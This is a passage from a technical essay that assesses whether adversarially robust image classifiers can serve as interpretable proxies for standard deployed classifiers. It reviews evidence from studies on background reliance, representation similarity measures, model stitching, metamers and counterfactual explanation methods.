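|---|---|---|
| Patches shuffled, which destroys the shape | 58.04% | 34.46% |
| Reduced to pure black and white | 16.96% | 53.89% |
| Reduced to a silhouette | 3.95% | 22.30% |

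The standard network could still name most objects from shuffled patches, while the robust network did much better when only an outline or silhouette was left. So people can see some of the features a proxy omits. For example, the engineer's classifier may depend heavily on a hummingbird's iridescent feathers. A proxy that relies on the bird's outline would give the feathers too little weight, and its pictures would make her classifier seem better at recognising shapes than it is.

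The networks' internal units were similarly biased toward simple content. In a robust version of AlexNet, an older and smaller network, Chen and colleagues found 40 more units that detect sky and 12 more that detect ceilings than in the standard version, but 30 fewer that detect dogs. If a researcher finds many background detectors in a robust network, adversarial training may therefore be part of the reason. These counts cover units throughout the network, most of them far from the final layer, so they don't show how much the predictions depend on the sky.

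Some of a proxy's weaknesses are unrelated to spurious cues. On pictures with reduced contrast, Gavrikov and colleagues measured accuracies of 83.62% for the standard ResNet-50 and 32.12% for the $\ell_2$-robust one. An engineer who tested only the proxy might warn customers that the deployed classifier fails in fog, although this weakness comes mostly from adversarial training.

### Reading a proxy's background faults

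The engineer's third premise, that both models rely on a feature about equally, is therefore doubtful for backgrounds, especially when the proxy is $\ell_2$-trained, like the one in Barlow. If such a proxy labels a garden with a feeder "hummingbird", the engineer's classifier may make the same mistake less often or not at all. The robust ResNet-50's lower mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet is consistent with this, though it also has other causes.

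She could reduce the exaggeration by choosing an $\ell_\infty$ proxy or a smaller $\ell_2$ budget, but either choice changes what else the proxy can show, and a small budget may make its explanations harder to read. The training recipe also matters. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a variant of adversarial training that also uses pictures altered to make the network more confident. Heatmaps for a network trained this way covered the background more than those for an ordinary robust network. This only hints that the network relies more on backgrounds, because heatmap overlap tracked sensitivity poorly on RIVAL10.

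Because of this bias, if removing a large background object doesn't change an $\ell_2$ proxy's prediction, that is mild evidence that it wouldn't change the prediction of a standard network trained on the same photographs. The inference doesn't extend to textures, small marks or invisible patterns, which the standard network may use more than the proxy does.

The engineer also can't correct for the exaggeration by, say, halving the reliance she measures in the proxy, because the doubling on ImageNet-9 is an average over many classes for one network with an unusually large budget. When Luo, Zhang and colleagues removed the backgrounds from 50 pictures of each ImageNet class, the accuracy of robust models fell sharply for some classes and rose for others. They did not run standard models on the same pictures, so the size of the exaggeration for any single class, including "hummingbird", is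 unknown.

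## How similar robust and standard models are inside

Photographs of empty feeders can show that a standard classifier makes the same mistake as the proxy, but they test one cue at a time. The engineer's second premise, that her classifier has learned the feature she found in the proxy, would be easier to defend if robust and standard networks shared most of their features. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) makes the strongest claim of this kind, that researchers can discover properties that apply "across all non-robust networks" by studying a single slightly robust one. The claim is limited to slightly robust networks, and the evidence for it is best at perturbation budgets far below those of most proxies.

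### Representation transfer

Springer and colleagues start from a source network $F$ and a target photograph $x$. They alter an unrelated photograph until its penultimate-layer representation in the source is close to that of the target. They then give the target and the altered picture $y$ to a second network $G$, and compute the cosine similarity of its two representations:

$$\frac{G(x)\cdot G(y)}{\|G(x)\|\,\|G(y)\|},\qquad\text{where }F(y)\approx F(x).$$

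The result is 1 if the two lists of activations are proportional. They describe a high value as good *representation transfer* from the source network to the second, and take it as a sign that the two networks' features overlap.

Suppose the target shows a hummingbird at a feeder, and the altered picture began as a photograph of a truck. If the source has features for bills and feeders, the search will add whatever activates them. A second network with the same two features will respond to the altered picture much as it does to the target. If it also has a feature for throat markings, which the source lacks, that feature will still respond as it did to the truck, lowering the similarity. But a second network with a feature for bills and none for feeders would score just as well as one with both. High transfer is therefore good evidence that the source omits little of what the second network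 uses, but any particular feature of the source may be missing from the second network.

Springer and colleagues used one standard ResNet-50 and nine robust ones, with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 5, as source networks. The second networks were 12 standard models, including four transformer-based ones, whose architecture is quite unlike a ResNet's. Each score is an average over 9,900 pairs of pictures. The table gives the scores for six of the 12 models at six of the ten budgets.

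| Second network | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.584 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.315 | 0.271 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CCT (transformer) | 0.048 | 0.202 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.144 | 0.093 |
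| CLIP (transformer) | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

These scores can be compared within a row but not between rows. Many networks' activations are never negative, so even two unrelated photographs have a positive cosine similarity, and its size depends on the network.

A little robustness in the source model raised the similarity for all 12 models. Similarity peaked at a budget of 0.1 for seven of the eight convolutional networks, at 0.5 for the other, and between 0.25 and 1 for the transformers. Spread evenly over a picture, a budget of 0.1 changes each value by only about a fifteenth of one brightness step, and a budget of 0.5 by a third.

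Barlow and *Salient ImageNet* both rely on a robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 3. At that budget, similarity was below its peak for all 12 models, and every budget from 0.1 to 1 gave higher similarity. Compared with the standard source, a budget of 3 gave higher similarity for eight models and lower similarity for four, including DenseNet121 and NASNetLarge. Springer and colleagues suspect that very robust networks ignore many of the non-robust features that standard networks use.

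### The limit on the change

The decline at larger budgets has another possible cause. Springer and colleagues let the search change each pixel value by at most 16/255 for every source network. A standard network's representation can move a long way within that limit, but a robust network's moves less. The limit permits an $\ell_2$ change of up to 24, eight times the training budget of 3, but even this may not be enough to reach the target. If the altered picture never came close to the target in the source network, a low similarity in the second network is weak evidence that the two have different features. Dividing each score by the similarity the search reached in the source would give a fairer comparison.

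The rise at small budgets is also hard to interpret. Suppose a standard source and the second network both detect feeders, but an invisible pattern can also activate the source's feeder feature. The search will probably use that pattern because it is the easiest way to match the target. The second network may not respond to it, in which case the similarity will be low even though both networks detect feeders. With a slightly robust source, the faintest patterns no longer work, so the search has to add something more substantial that other networks are more likely to respond to.

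Poor transfer between standard networks therefore does not show that they share few features, though Springer and colleagues suggest it may. Ilyas and colleagues found that several architectures could learn useful patterns from pictures made with one standard ResNet-50, which suggests that standard networks do share features. It is safer to conclude only that pictures made with a slightly robust network affect other networks more predictably than pictures made with a standard or very robust one. An engineer who studies a proxy's visualizations is looking at pictures of this kind.

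On CIFAR-10, the similarity peaked at a budget of 0.03 or 0.05 for all ten models tested. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so the same $\ell_2$ budget allows a change seven times larger per value on CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to about 0.35 on ImageNet, within the range of the ImageNet peaks. Past the peak, however, similarity fell more steeply than on ImageNet. At a budget of 0.5, which corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet, the robust source did worse than the standard one for all ten models.

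### Similarity on ordinary photographs

Researchers more often compare two networks by giving both the same unaltered photographs. The usual measure is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let $A$ be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron, and let $B$ be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F},$$

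where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent description is easier to picture. For every pair of photographs, one records how similar their activations are in the first network, and does the same for the second network. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists, so it runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't require the neurons of the two networks to correspond.

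Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare the layers of robust and standard networks with the same architecture and data. On CIFAR-10 and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, they found "a very low degree of similarity" between the two kinds of network. Only nearby layers resembled each other in the standard networks, but even distant layers did in the robust ones. They interpret this as a lack of specialisation between layers.

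CKA tends to overstate how much two networks have in common, so a low value is stronger evidence that they differ. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one network with a neuron that detects cats' ears and another with a neuron that detects cats' tails. Suppose half the photographs show a cat, with the ears visible in 90% of those and the tail, independently, in 80%. The two neurons have a correlation of 0.74. For single neurons, CKA is the square of the correlation, so it is 0.55 even though the neurons detect different things.

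Two networks can have a high CKA while relying on different features, and this problem is worst near the output. If two networks sort photographs into ten classes perfectly, and each maps all the pictures of a class to a single point, with the ten points equally far apart, their CKA is exactly 1. This holds even if one recognises hummingbirds by the bill and the other by the feeder.

By the same reasoning, a difference in accuracy can lower CKA even when the features are the same. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, compared the penultimate layers of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. CKA was 0.97 for two standard networks, 0.94 for two robust ones, and 0.54 for a robust and a standard one. But the standard networks were about 95% accurate and the robust ones about 80%, so the robust ones must have separated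 the classes less cleanly. Without a standard network with 80% accuracy as a control, it is unclear how much of the drop to 0.54 comes from different features.

### Inverted pictures

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, tried to separate features that occur together by applying the inversion procedure to pairs of pictures from different classes. In their example, inverting a cat through the network that detects tails turns a picture of a toucan into a toucan with a cat's tail. The network that detects ears does not respond to this picture, so the measured similarity between the two networks drops, as it should. Inversion does not tightly limit how much the picture may change, unlike the search in the transfer experiments.

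Across nine standard ImageNet architectures, the average CKA similarity was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted images. Similarity between architectures increased with their robustness. Jones and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, regardless of architecture.

That conclusion concerns robust networks, but the work also compares them with standard ones. It reports an "asymmetric overlap" between the two and describes their representations as highly entangled. Jones adds that making an architecture more robust increases its similarity to every other architecture, "at any level of robustness". This disagrees with the decline Springer and colleagues found beyond a budget of 1, possibly in part because of the limit they placed on the change.

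Engstrom and colleagues found that inverting a picture through a standard network usually leaves it looking unchanged, so in practice the toucan would gain faint static instead of a cat's tail. A second network that also detects tails might not respond to that static. Low similarity between standard networks on inverted pictures can therefore mean that they have different features, or only that different invisible patterns activate the same features. Robust training removes many of these patterns, so it would raise the measured similarity even if the networks' visible features stayed the same.

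Nanda and colleagues developed a closely related measure called STIR and applied it in both directions to robust and standard networks. They start from random noise and search for pictures $X'$ that have nearly the same representations in network $A$ as a set of photographs $X$. They then check whether network $B$ also responds to the two sets alike:

$$\mathrm{STIR}(B\mid A)=\mathrm{CKA}\big(B(X),\,B(X')\big).$$

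They also recorded how often the two networks made the same prediction for the new pictures. The robust networks had an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 on CIFAR-10. The two values in the first two rows below come from swapping the roles of the networks.

| Network that supplies the pictures | Network tested on them | STIR | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Another standard one | 0.56 and 0.61 | 34.7% and 52.1% |
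| Robust | Another robust one | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89.1% and 90.1% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.51 | 55.5% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.41 | 14.0% |

The third row covers the engineer's situation, a robust proxy and a standard deployed model. On these figures, a robust network is about as good a guide to a standard one as another standard network with the same architecture. STIR is slightly lower, but the predictions agree slightly more often. By contrast, on the same dataset and at the same budget, Springer and colleagues found a robust source clearly worse than a standard one, with a similarity of 0.546 against 0.691 for a ResNet-50. The two studies use different networks and measures, but the difference in results suggests that the limit on the change did exaggerate the decline.

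This still only moderately supports using a proxy. The standard network gave a different label to nearly half the pictures that the robust network could hardly distinguish from ordinary photographs. The standard network must be responding to something in them that the robust network does not respond to, which is consistent with the proxy omitting some of the standard network's cues.

In the last row, the robust network's predictions matched the standard network's 14% of the time, where guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Pictures that match a photograph in a standard network tend to look like noise, so the robust network is unlikely to recognize an object in them. The low agreement reflects how easily a search can fool a standard network, and is not evidence that the standard network lacks the robust network's features.

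Even the high scores for pairs of robust networks are averages over typical results of the search. When Nanda and colleagues searched instead for pictures that match in one network and differ as much as possible in the other, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair, including two robust networks that differed only in their random starting points. Two networks can therefore respond alike to most pictures that match in one of them and still differ almost completely on some.

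### Universality among robust networks

The *universality hypothesis* is the idea that networks trained on the same task learn the same features, whatever their architecture or random starting point. Jones and colleagues proposed a modified version in which this holds once training is constrained enough, for example by a robustness requirement. They suggest that analyzing one robust network could then offer insight into every other network.

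In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested the modified hypothesis on the full ImageNet, its 100-class subset and CIFAR-10. Since CKA has known weaknesses, they added three other measures. *Procrustes* similarity rotates one network's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. *Jaccard* similarity finds each picture's ten nearest neighbours in both networks, then divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct pictures across the two lists. The last measure compares the overall shape, or topology, of the two networks' representations.

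On the full ImageNet, representations of ordinary photographs became more alike by all four measures as the budget rose to 3. On the other two datasets, only the Jaccard measure correlated significantly with robustness. For inverted pictures, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets, as expected if robustness mainly removes the invisible patterns that differ between networks.

As the budget rose, two robust networks became less likely to give the same label to an ordinary photograph. Falling accuracy probably explains part of this, because two networks that are both wrong can choose different wrong labels. But Klabunde and colleagues also took ImageNet networks with a budget of 3 and replaced the final layer with a new one trained on the same representations. These networks were less accurate than the originals, yet they agreed with each other more often than the originals did,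 and more often than standard networks did. The only exceptions were some pairs involving a weak ResNet-18. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how the original final layers weigh the features.

Methods that rank a proxy's features by their weights can produce different rankings for robust networks that share the same features. The importance score of Singla and Feizi and the components of Neuhaus and colleagues both multiply each activation by its weight in the final layer. Two robust networks might both have a feature for feeders, but its weight might be large enough to put it near the top of the list in only one of them. An engineer who examined the other network would conclude that feeders are unimportant. This problem affects Barlow less, because it does not use the robust network's final layer when it inspects a standard model.

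The comparison also shows that a high similarity score guarantees little about behaviour. On ImageNet, Klabunde and colleagues separated the photographs on which two robust networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. By three of the four measures, the networks' representations were *more* similar on the photographs where their predictions differed. The researchers recommend treating such measures as exploratory tools and confirming any conclusion in another way.

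All of these comparisons are between networks with the same budget, either standard with standard or robust with equally robust. They are evidence about whether one robust proxy can replace another, but not about whether either resembles a standard model. If robust networks do converge, a second proxy is also a poor check on the first, because an engineer who finds a feeder in both may only have found something that adversarial training encourages in any network.

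Robust proxies also differ from one another. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with ordinary adversarial training and with two variants of it, TRADES and MART. The networks had similar accuracy with and without attacks, but STIR between methods was generally only around 0.5. TRADES and ordinary adversarial training were closer to each other. The training method can therefore affect what a proxy responds to even when accuracy is similar.

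### Joining two networks

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher cuts two trained networks, $f$ and $g$, and feeds the output of the first part of $f$ into the last part of $g$:

$$h(x)=g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Here $f_{\le i}$ is the first network up to layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ is the second network after layer $j$. Only the linear connection $T$ is trainable. If the combined network $h$ performs a task well, the two representations are compatible for that task.

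Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched together robust and standard ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. When they trained the connection for ordinary accuracy, the combined network worked about as well as the originals, regardless of where they made the cut or which network came first. Taken alone, this result seems to strongly support using robust models as proxies for standard ones.

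Balogh and Jelasity found robustness much harder to preserve, even when they trained the connection adversarially. A combined network with a standard first part lost its robustness if the cut came after the first few layers, and one with a robust first part stayed robust only if the cut was near the output. They conclude that robust and standard networks differ most in the middle layers, after the network processes edges and colours but before it clearly groups pictures by class.

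They then showed that successfully connecting two networks near the output is weak evidence that the networks are similar inside. They attached the last layers of a network that reads house numbers to the first part of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the result could still classify CIFAR-10 pictures. A feature for the digit 7 has nothing to do with horses or ships, but the last layers of both networks merely separate ten groups, and the connection can learn which group goes with which label.

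The same thing could happen with two bird classifiers. Suppose the first part of one recognises hummingbirds by the feeder, and the last part of the other uses a signal about bills. Training the connection on labelled photographs can convert the feeder signal into the bill signal, so the combined network would be accurate even though the two originals rely on different things. Balogh and Jelasity argue that it makes no sense to call two representations similar without saying for what purpose. The engineer wants to predict how her classifier responds to a feeder, and the combined network's overall accuracy does not show whether the two models are similar in that respect. Most work on robust proxies also examines the penultimate layer, close to the output, where even networks trained on unrelated tasks are easy to join.

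### Metamers and human recognition

The same kind of search can also compare networks with people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a photograph. They call the result a *model metamer*, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. People then tried to assign each metamer to one of 16 categories.

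For all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, people's recognition of metamers made from the last layers fell to near chance. Adversarial training made late-layer metamers much easier to recognise, although still harder than photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not help, so the adversarial direction of the changes matters. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help either, so robust networks' preference for shape is probably not what makes their metamers recognisable.

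Feather and colleagues also found that people recognised a network's metamers more often when other networks recognised them too. They infer that each network ignores its own set of differences beyond those the task requires it to ignore. The finding supports the use of proxies, since it suggests that a network whose metamers people can recognise also has more in common with other networks. But a network can recognise a metamer's category without sharing the features of the network used to make it. For example, it could label a metamer "bird" because of the bill, even if the original network relied mainly on the branch.

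More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability correlated strongly (0.73) across 26 standard and robust vision networks, but mostly because networks with adversarial training differed from those without it. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Twenty-five networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result gives no reason to choose the most robust network available in the hope of more recognisable metamers.

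### Choosing a robustness budget

The budget affects both how readable a proxy is and how well it represents a standard model, and the best value may differ between the two. Much of the work on proxies has produced its readable visualizations with budgets of around 3 on ImageNet, but representation transfer to standard models peaked between 0.1 and 1. The limit on the change may have pushed that peak too low, so these figures are more a reason to try smaller budgets than a precise recommendation.

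Some other evidence also favours smaller budgets. Nanda and colleagues compared a standard network with two robust ones, one with weaker adversarial training than the other. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, CKA with the standard network was 0.64 for the less robust network and 0.56 for the more robust one, but the less robust network was also more accurate, which could explain the difference. On pictures generated from the robust networks, STIR was almost the same, at 0.52 and 0.51. Less robust proxies are also closer to standard models in accuracy.

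Cianfarani and colleagues found that changing the perturbation budget can drastically alter a network's deeper layers, even with the same norm and architecture. A feature found in those layers at a budget of 3 may therefore be absent at 0.5. They also found that networks trained against different kinds of perturbation resemble each other more at small budgets, so the choice between an $\ell_2$ and an $\ell_\infty$ proxy should matter less there.

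The best budget also depends on the deployed model. In the transfer experiments, the best source had a budget of 0.1 for most convolutional networks and 1 for CLIP. All the sources were ResNet-50s, so the best value might differ with another proxy architecture. An engineer could measure transfer from several robust networks to her own classifier, but she would also need to check how closely the altered pictures match their targets in each proxy. The transfer score also averages over all the features, so it could be high even if her classifier has no feature for feeders.

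If she is looking for large objects such as feeders, a budget of 3 is a reasonable start, because adversarial training at that level does not stop a network from using such objects and the visualizations will be easy to read. She can then look for the same feature in a proxy with a budget of 0.25 or 0.5, using real photographs with and without feeders if the visualizations are unclear. If the feature is much weaker in that proxy, strong adversarial training has probably exaggerated it. If she is worried about fine texture or small marks, a budget of 0.25 or 0.5 is a better start, though the visualizations may be harder to interpret.

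## Ways to test a proxy's finding on the deployed model

A feeder feature that appears in several proxies may still be missing from the engineer's deployed classifier, so she has to include that classifier in the test. Some methods do this while keeping the proxy's readable pictures, and others try to make the deployed model readable enough to explain directly.

### Looking for the proxy's feature in another network

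Neuhaus and colleagues designed SpuFix to repair classifiers, but it can also be used to look for a proxy's feature in another network. It starts from the contributions $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ of the neural PCA components to the robust network's score for class $k$. When a component that the researchers marked as spurious contributes positively, SpuFix subtracts that contribution from the score, without retraining the network. For example, a picture that shows more feeder than the average hummingbird photograph loses the extra score that the feeder added.

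A different classifier has no such components. It does have its own list $\tilde\psi_k(x)$ of the amounts that its penultimate neurons contribute to the score of class $k$. SpuFix searches this list for the direction $b$ that has the highest covariance with the proxy's component over the training photographs $x_s$ of the class:

$$b_l=\arg\max_{\|b\|_2=1}\sum_s\big\langle b,\ \tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big\rangle\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s).$$

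The sum is the inner product of $b$ with the fixed vector $c_l=\sum_s(\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)$. An inner product with a fixed vector is largest when $b$ points the same way, so the solution is simply

$$b_l=\frac{c_l}{\|c_l\|_2}.$$

SpuFix then removes the positive contribution along $b_l$ from the classifier's score. If a class has several spurious components, a least-squares fit separates the overlapping directions before this removal. When applied to the robust network itself, the procedure recovers the original components.

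The table shows how SpuFix changes the mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet, the collection of photographs that contain a cue without the object. The last column is the share of the gap to a perfect score of 1 that SpuFix closes.

| Model | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
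| ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 6% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 3% |

The improvement is much smaller for the standard models. This may be because they rely less on the cues, which leaves less to remove, or because the matched directions capture the cues poorly, so the models still rely on the cues after the repair.

Weaker reliance can't easily account for the whole pattern. ConvNeXt-L starts further from a perfect score than VOLO-D5 and should have more to gain, yet it gains less. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute a vision transformer's smaller improvement to the transfer. But they don't report how closely the matched directions follow the proxy's components, so we can't tell from these figures how much each explanation contributes. Even a perfect match would not bring the scores to 1, since SpuFix closes only 36% of the gap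 in the robust network, where the match is exact.

One likely cause of poor matches is that the formula maximises covariance, which favours directions that vary a lot. Suppose a classifier has a feeder direction with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the proxy's component. It also has a perpendicular direction for how close the bird is, with a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.3. Their covariances with the component are in the ratio 0.9 to 1.5, so the matched direction leans towards the bird's distance, even though the feeder direction correlates much more strongly with the component.

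The formula also returns a direction when the classifier has no feeder feature at all, and the direction can look convincing on the photographs used to find it. Suppose the classifier's activations are pure noise that varies equally in $D$ dimensions, and the class has $n$ training photographs. On those photographs, the correlation between the matched direction and the proxy's component will be about

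$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{D+n}}.$$

With 2,048 neurons and 1,300 photographs, chance alone would give a correlation of 0.78 if the same photographs were used to find the direction and to test it. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, but even 50 dimensions would give 0.19 by chance. An engineer should find the direction on half the photographs and measure the correlation on the other half, where noise would give a value near zero.

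A correlation that survives this check could still come from something that often appears with feeders, such as small birds. She can rule that out by adding and removing feeders in otherwise identical pictures and checking that the activation along $b_l$ changes accordingly. She should also compare the effect of removing $b_l$ on the "hummingbird" score with the effect of removing random directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along $b_l$.

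If $b_l$ passes both tests, it supports a limited claim about mechanism, that the last layer carries a signal that tracks the presence of feeders and raises the "hummingbird" score. The method doesn't show how the earlier layers compute that signal. If she finds no good match, she can't conclude that the classifier ignores feeders, because it may represent them in a way that no single direction captures.

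### Combining two models' gradients

Counterfactual methods use both models to edit a picture until the deployed classifier changes its answer. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, draws the edit. At each step, a gradient pushes the picture towards the new class. Let $a$ be the deployed classifier's gradient and $r$ the robust classifier's. The method allows only directions in a cone of 30 degrees around $a$. If $r$ is inside the cone, the method uses $r$. If not, it uses the direction on the edge of the cone that is closest to $r$:

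$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{a}{\|a\|_2}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{r_\perp}{\|r_\perp\|_2},$$

where $r_\perp$ is the part of $r$ perpendicular to $a$.

A very short step along $u$ raises the deployed classifier's score at 87% of the fastest possible rate, since $\cos 30^\circ\approx0.87$. Measured by squared length, three quarters of $u$ comes from the deployed classifier and one quarter from the robust one. These figures don't show that the edit explains the deployed classifier, because that classifier's part looks like static to a person, and most of the visible change may come from the robust quarter.

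*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* reports results that help separate the two contributions. For each classifier under study, it edited 300 photographs towards a similar class, such as cheetahs towards leopards, and tested whether other networks classified the edited images as the new class. One of the classifiers under study had random weights.

| Classifier under study | Cone projection | New class according to a standard Swin transformer | New class according to the robust ResNet-50 |
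|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | yes | 54% | 28% |
| ConvNeXt-L | no | 20% | 1% |
| Random weights | yes | 14% | 21% |
| Random weights | no | 0% | 1% |

ConvNeXt-L makes a large difference to the edits when they are evaluated with the Swin transformer (54%, against 14% for random weights), but little or no difference when they are evaluated with the robust network (28% against 21%, a small gap compared with the variation between classes). A plausible explanation is that ConvNeXt-L contributes patterns that another standard network recognises and a robust one does not, while the robust gradient supplies much of the visible content.

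The paper proposes discarding every edited picture that the classifier under study does not assign to the new class. This would have removed all the edits for the random network and kept about 95% of those for ConvNeXt-L.

A picture that passes this filter supports a claim about the deployed model's behaviour, but only about the edit as a whole. Suppose an edit adds a feeder to a photograph of a garden, and an engineer's classifier now labels it "hummingbird". Either the feeder or the faint static added with it may be responsible. The engineer can check by copying only the feeder into the original photograph and smoothing away the fine detail of the change. If the label reverts, the visible feeder was not enough to change it.

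The diffusion model can also cause a visible change. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, the standard classifier's gradients failed mainly at making healthy eyes look diseased. When the aim was to make diseased eyes look healthy, the lesions disappeared even with those gradients. This suggests that the diffusion model tends to generate healthy eyes regardless of what the classifier relies on, so a lesion's disappearance is weaker evidence about the classifier than its appearance.

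### A path measured by a robust network

In the path method of Zaher and colleagues, the deployed classifier has an even smaller role. The length of a small change $\delta$ along the path depends on how much it alters several layers of a robust ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3:

$$\text{squared length}=\sum_k w_k\,\|J_k(x)\,\delta\|_2^2.$$

Here $J_k(x)\,\delta$ is the resulting change in layer $k$, and $w_k$ corrects for the layer's size. A *geodesic* is the shortest path under this measure.

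For the first 200 steps, the search shortens a path between the original image and a real photograph of the new class without using the deployed classifier. For the next 300 steps, it also moves the end of the path, with a growing penalty if the classifier does not assign the final image to the new class. Every 50 steps, it cuts the path back to the image closest to the original that the classifier assigns to that class.

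The robust network and the generator largely determine how the image changes, and the deployed classifier determines how far the change has to go. Even if two classifiers relied on quite different features of a dog, the method could turn a cat into a dog through much the same changes for both, stopping at slightly different points.

In the formula Zaher and colleagues use, a change that barely affects the robust network's layers adds almost nothing to a path's length. This suggests that their measure doesn't penalize adversarial changes, although they argue that it does. Robust layers did give visibly smoother paths than standard ones, so they help in some way. But the realistic results are probably due in large part to the generator and to starting from a real photograph of the new class.

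The evaluation also doesn't settle where the explanation comes from. The final image changed the classifier's answer in 95% of cases, but simpler methods did so in 92% to 98%. The method's largest advantages are in distances measured with another robust network, which favours a method that minimises that kind of distance. One score uses the classifier's own penultimate layer, dividing the rise in the new class's score by the size of the change in that layer. The method reached 0.43, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative. This shows that the edits change the classifier's answer efficiently, but not that they show the classifier's usual reasons for its answers.

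When Zaher and colleagues started from 15 different photographs of the new class, the results were similar. For cats turned into dogs, they differed from one another about a fifth as much as random dog photographs do. This suggests that the choice of starting photograph matters little, but a method that ignored the classifier would pass the same test. A more informative control would use two classifiers trained to rely on different cues and check that their explanations differ accordingly.

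Another problem is that the robust network was trained on ImageNet, while two of the three test datasets contain human faces and plant leaves. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is most reliable when the generator and the robust network cover similar kinds of images.

### Explaining the deployed model without a proxy

If the deployed model's gradients are unreadable because they fluctuate from one point to the next, averaging may help. *Randomised smoothing* replaces a classifier $f$ with its average output on noisy copies of the picture:

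$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x+\sigma z)\big],\qquad \nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla f(x+\sigma z)\big],$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. In 2019, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton showed in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that smoothed classifiers have readable gradients much like those of adversarially trained ones.

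A ripple $\sin(mx)$ can dominate a gradient while hardly affecting the output. Averaging multiplies the ripple by $e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}$, so if $m\sigma$ is 3, only about 1% of it remains.

A faint but consistent cue survives smoothing better. Averaging over the noise doesn't change a weighted sum of pixels, because the noise has a mean of zero. In the example of the two hospitals, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every value would lower the accuracy of the scanner pattern from 99.7% to 96%. A smoothed classifier could therefore still rely on a cue that adversarial training would remove from a proxy, although the classifier's gradient would show the cue as speckle.

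However, the explanation now describes $f_\sigma$, which may be a poor stand-in for $f$. In a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.25 has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 97, more than 30 times the usual adversarial training budget. A network that has never trained on noisy pictures will misclassify many of them. Developers therefore usually train the underlying network on noise, but that produces a different model from the deployed one. Before relying on a smoothed explanation, the engineer should check how often $f_\sigma$ and her classifier agree on ordinary photographs.

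Placing a denoiser $D$ in front of the classifier $f$ gives a combined model, $f(D(x+\sigma z))$, without retraining the classifier. The combined model's gradient passes through the denoiser, which suppresses changes that look like noise. The denoiser will also suppress any real cue that looks like noise, so the combined model may miss the same patterns as a robust proxy.

A denoiser alone doesn't seem to be enough for readable edits. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, the standard classifier's edits stayed barely visible even though it received a denoised picture at every step. But the denoiser does matter, because when *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* left it out and kept the cone projection, ConvNeXt-L assigned 37% of the edits to the new class, down from 95%.

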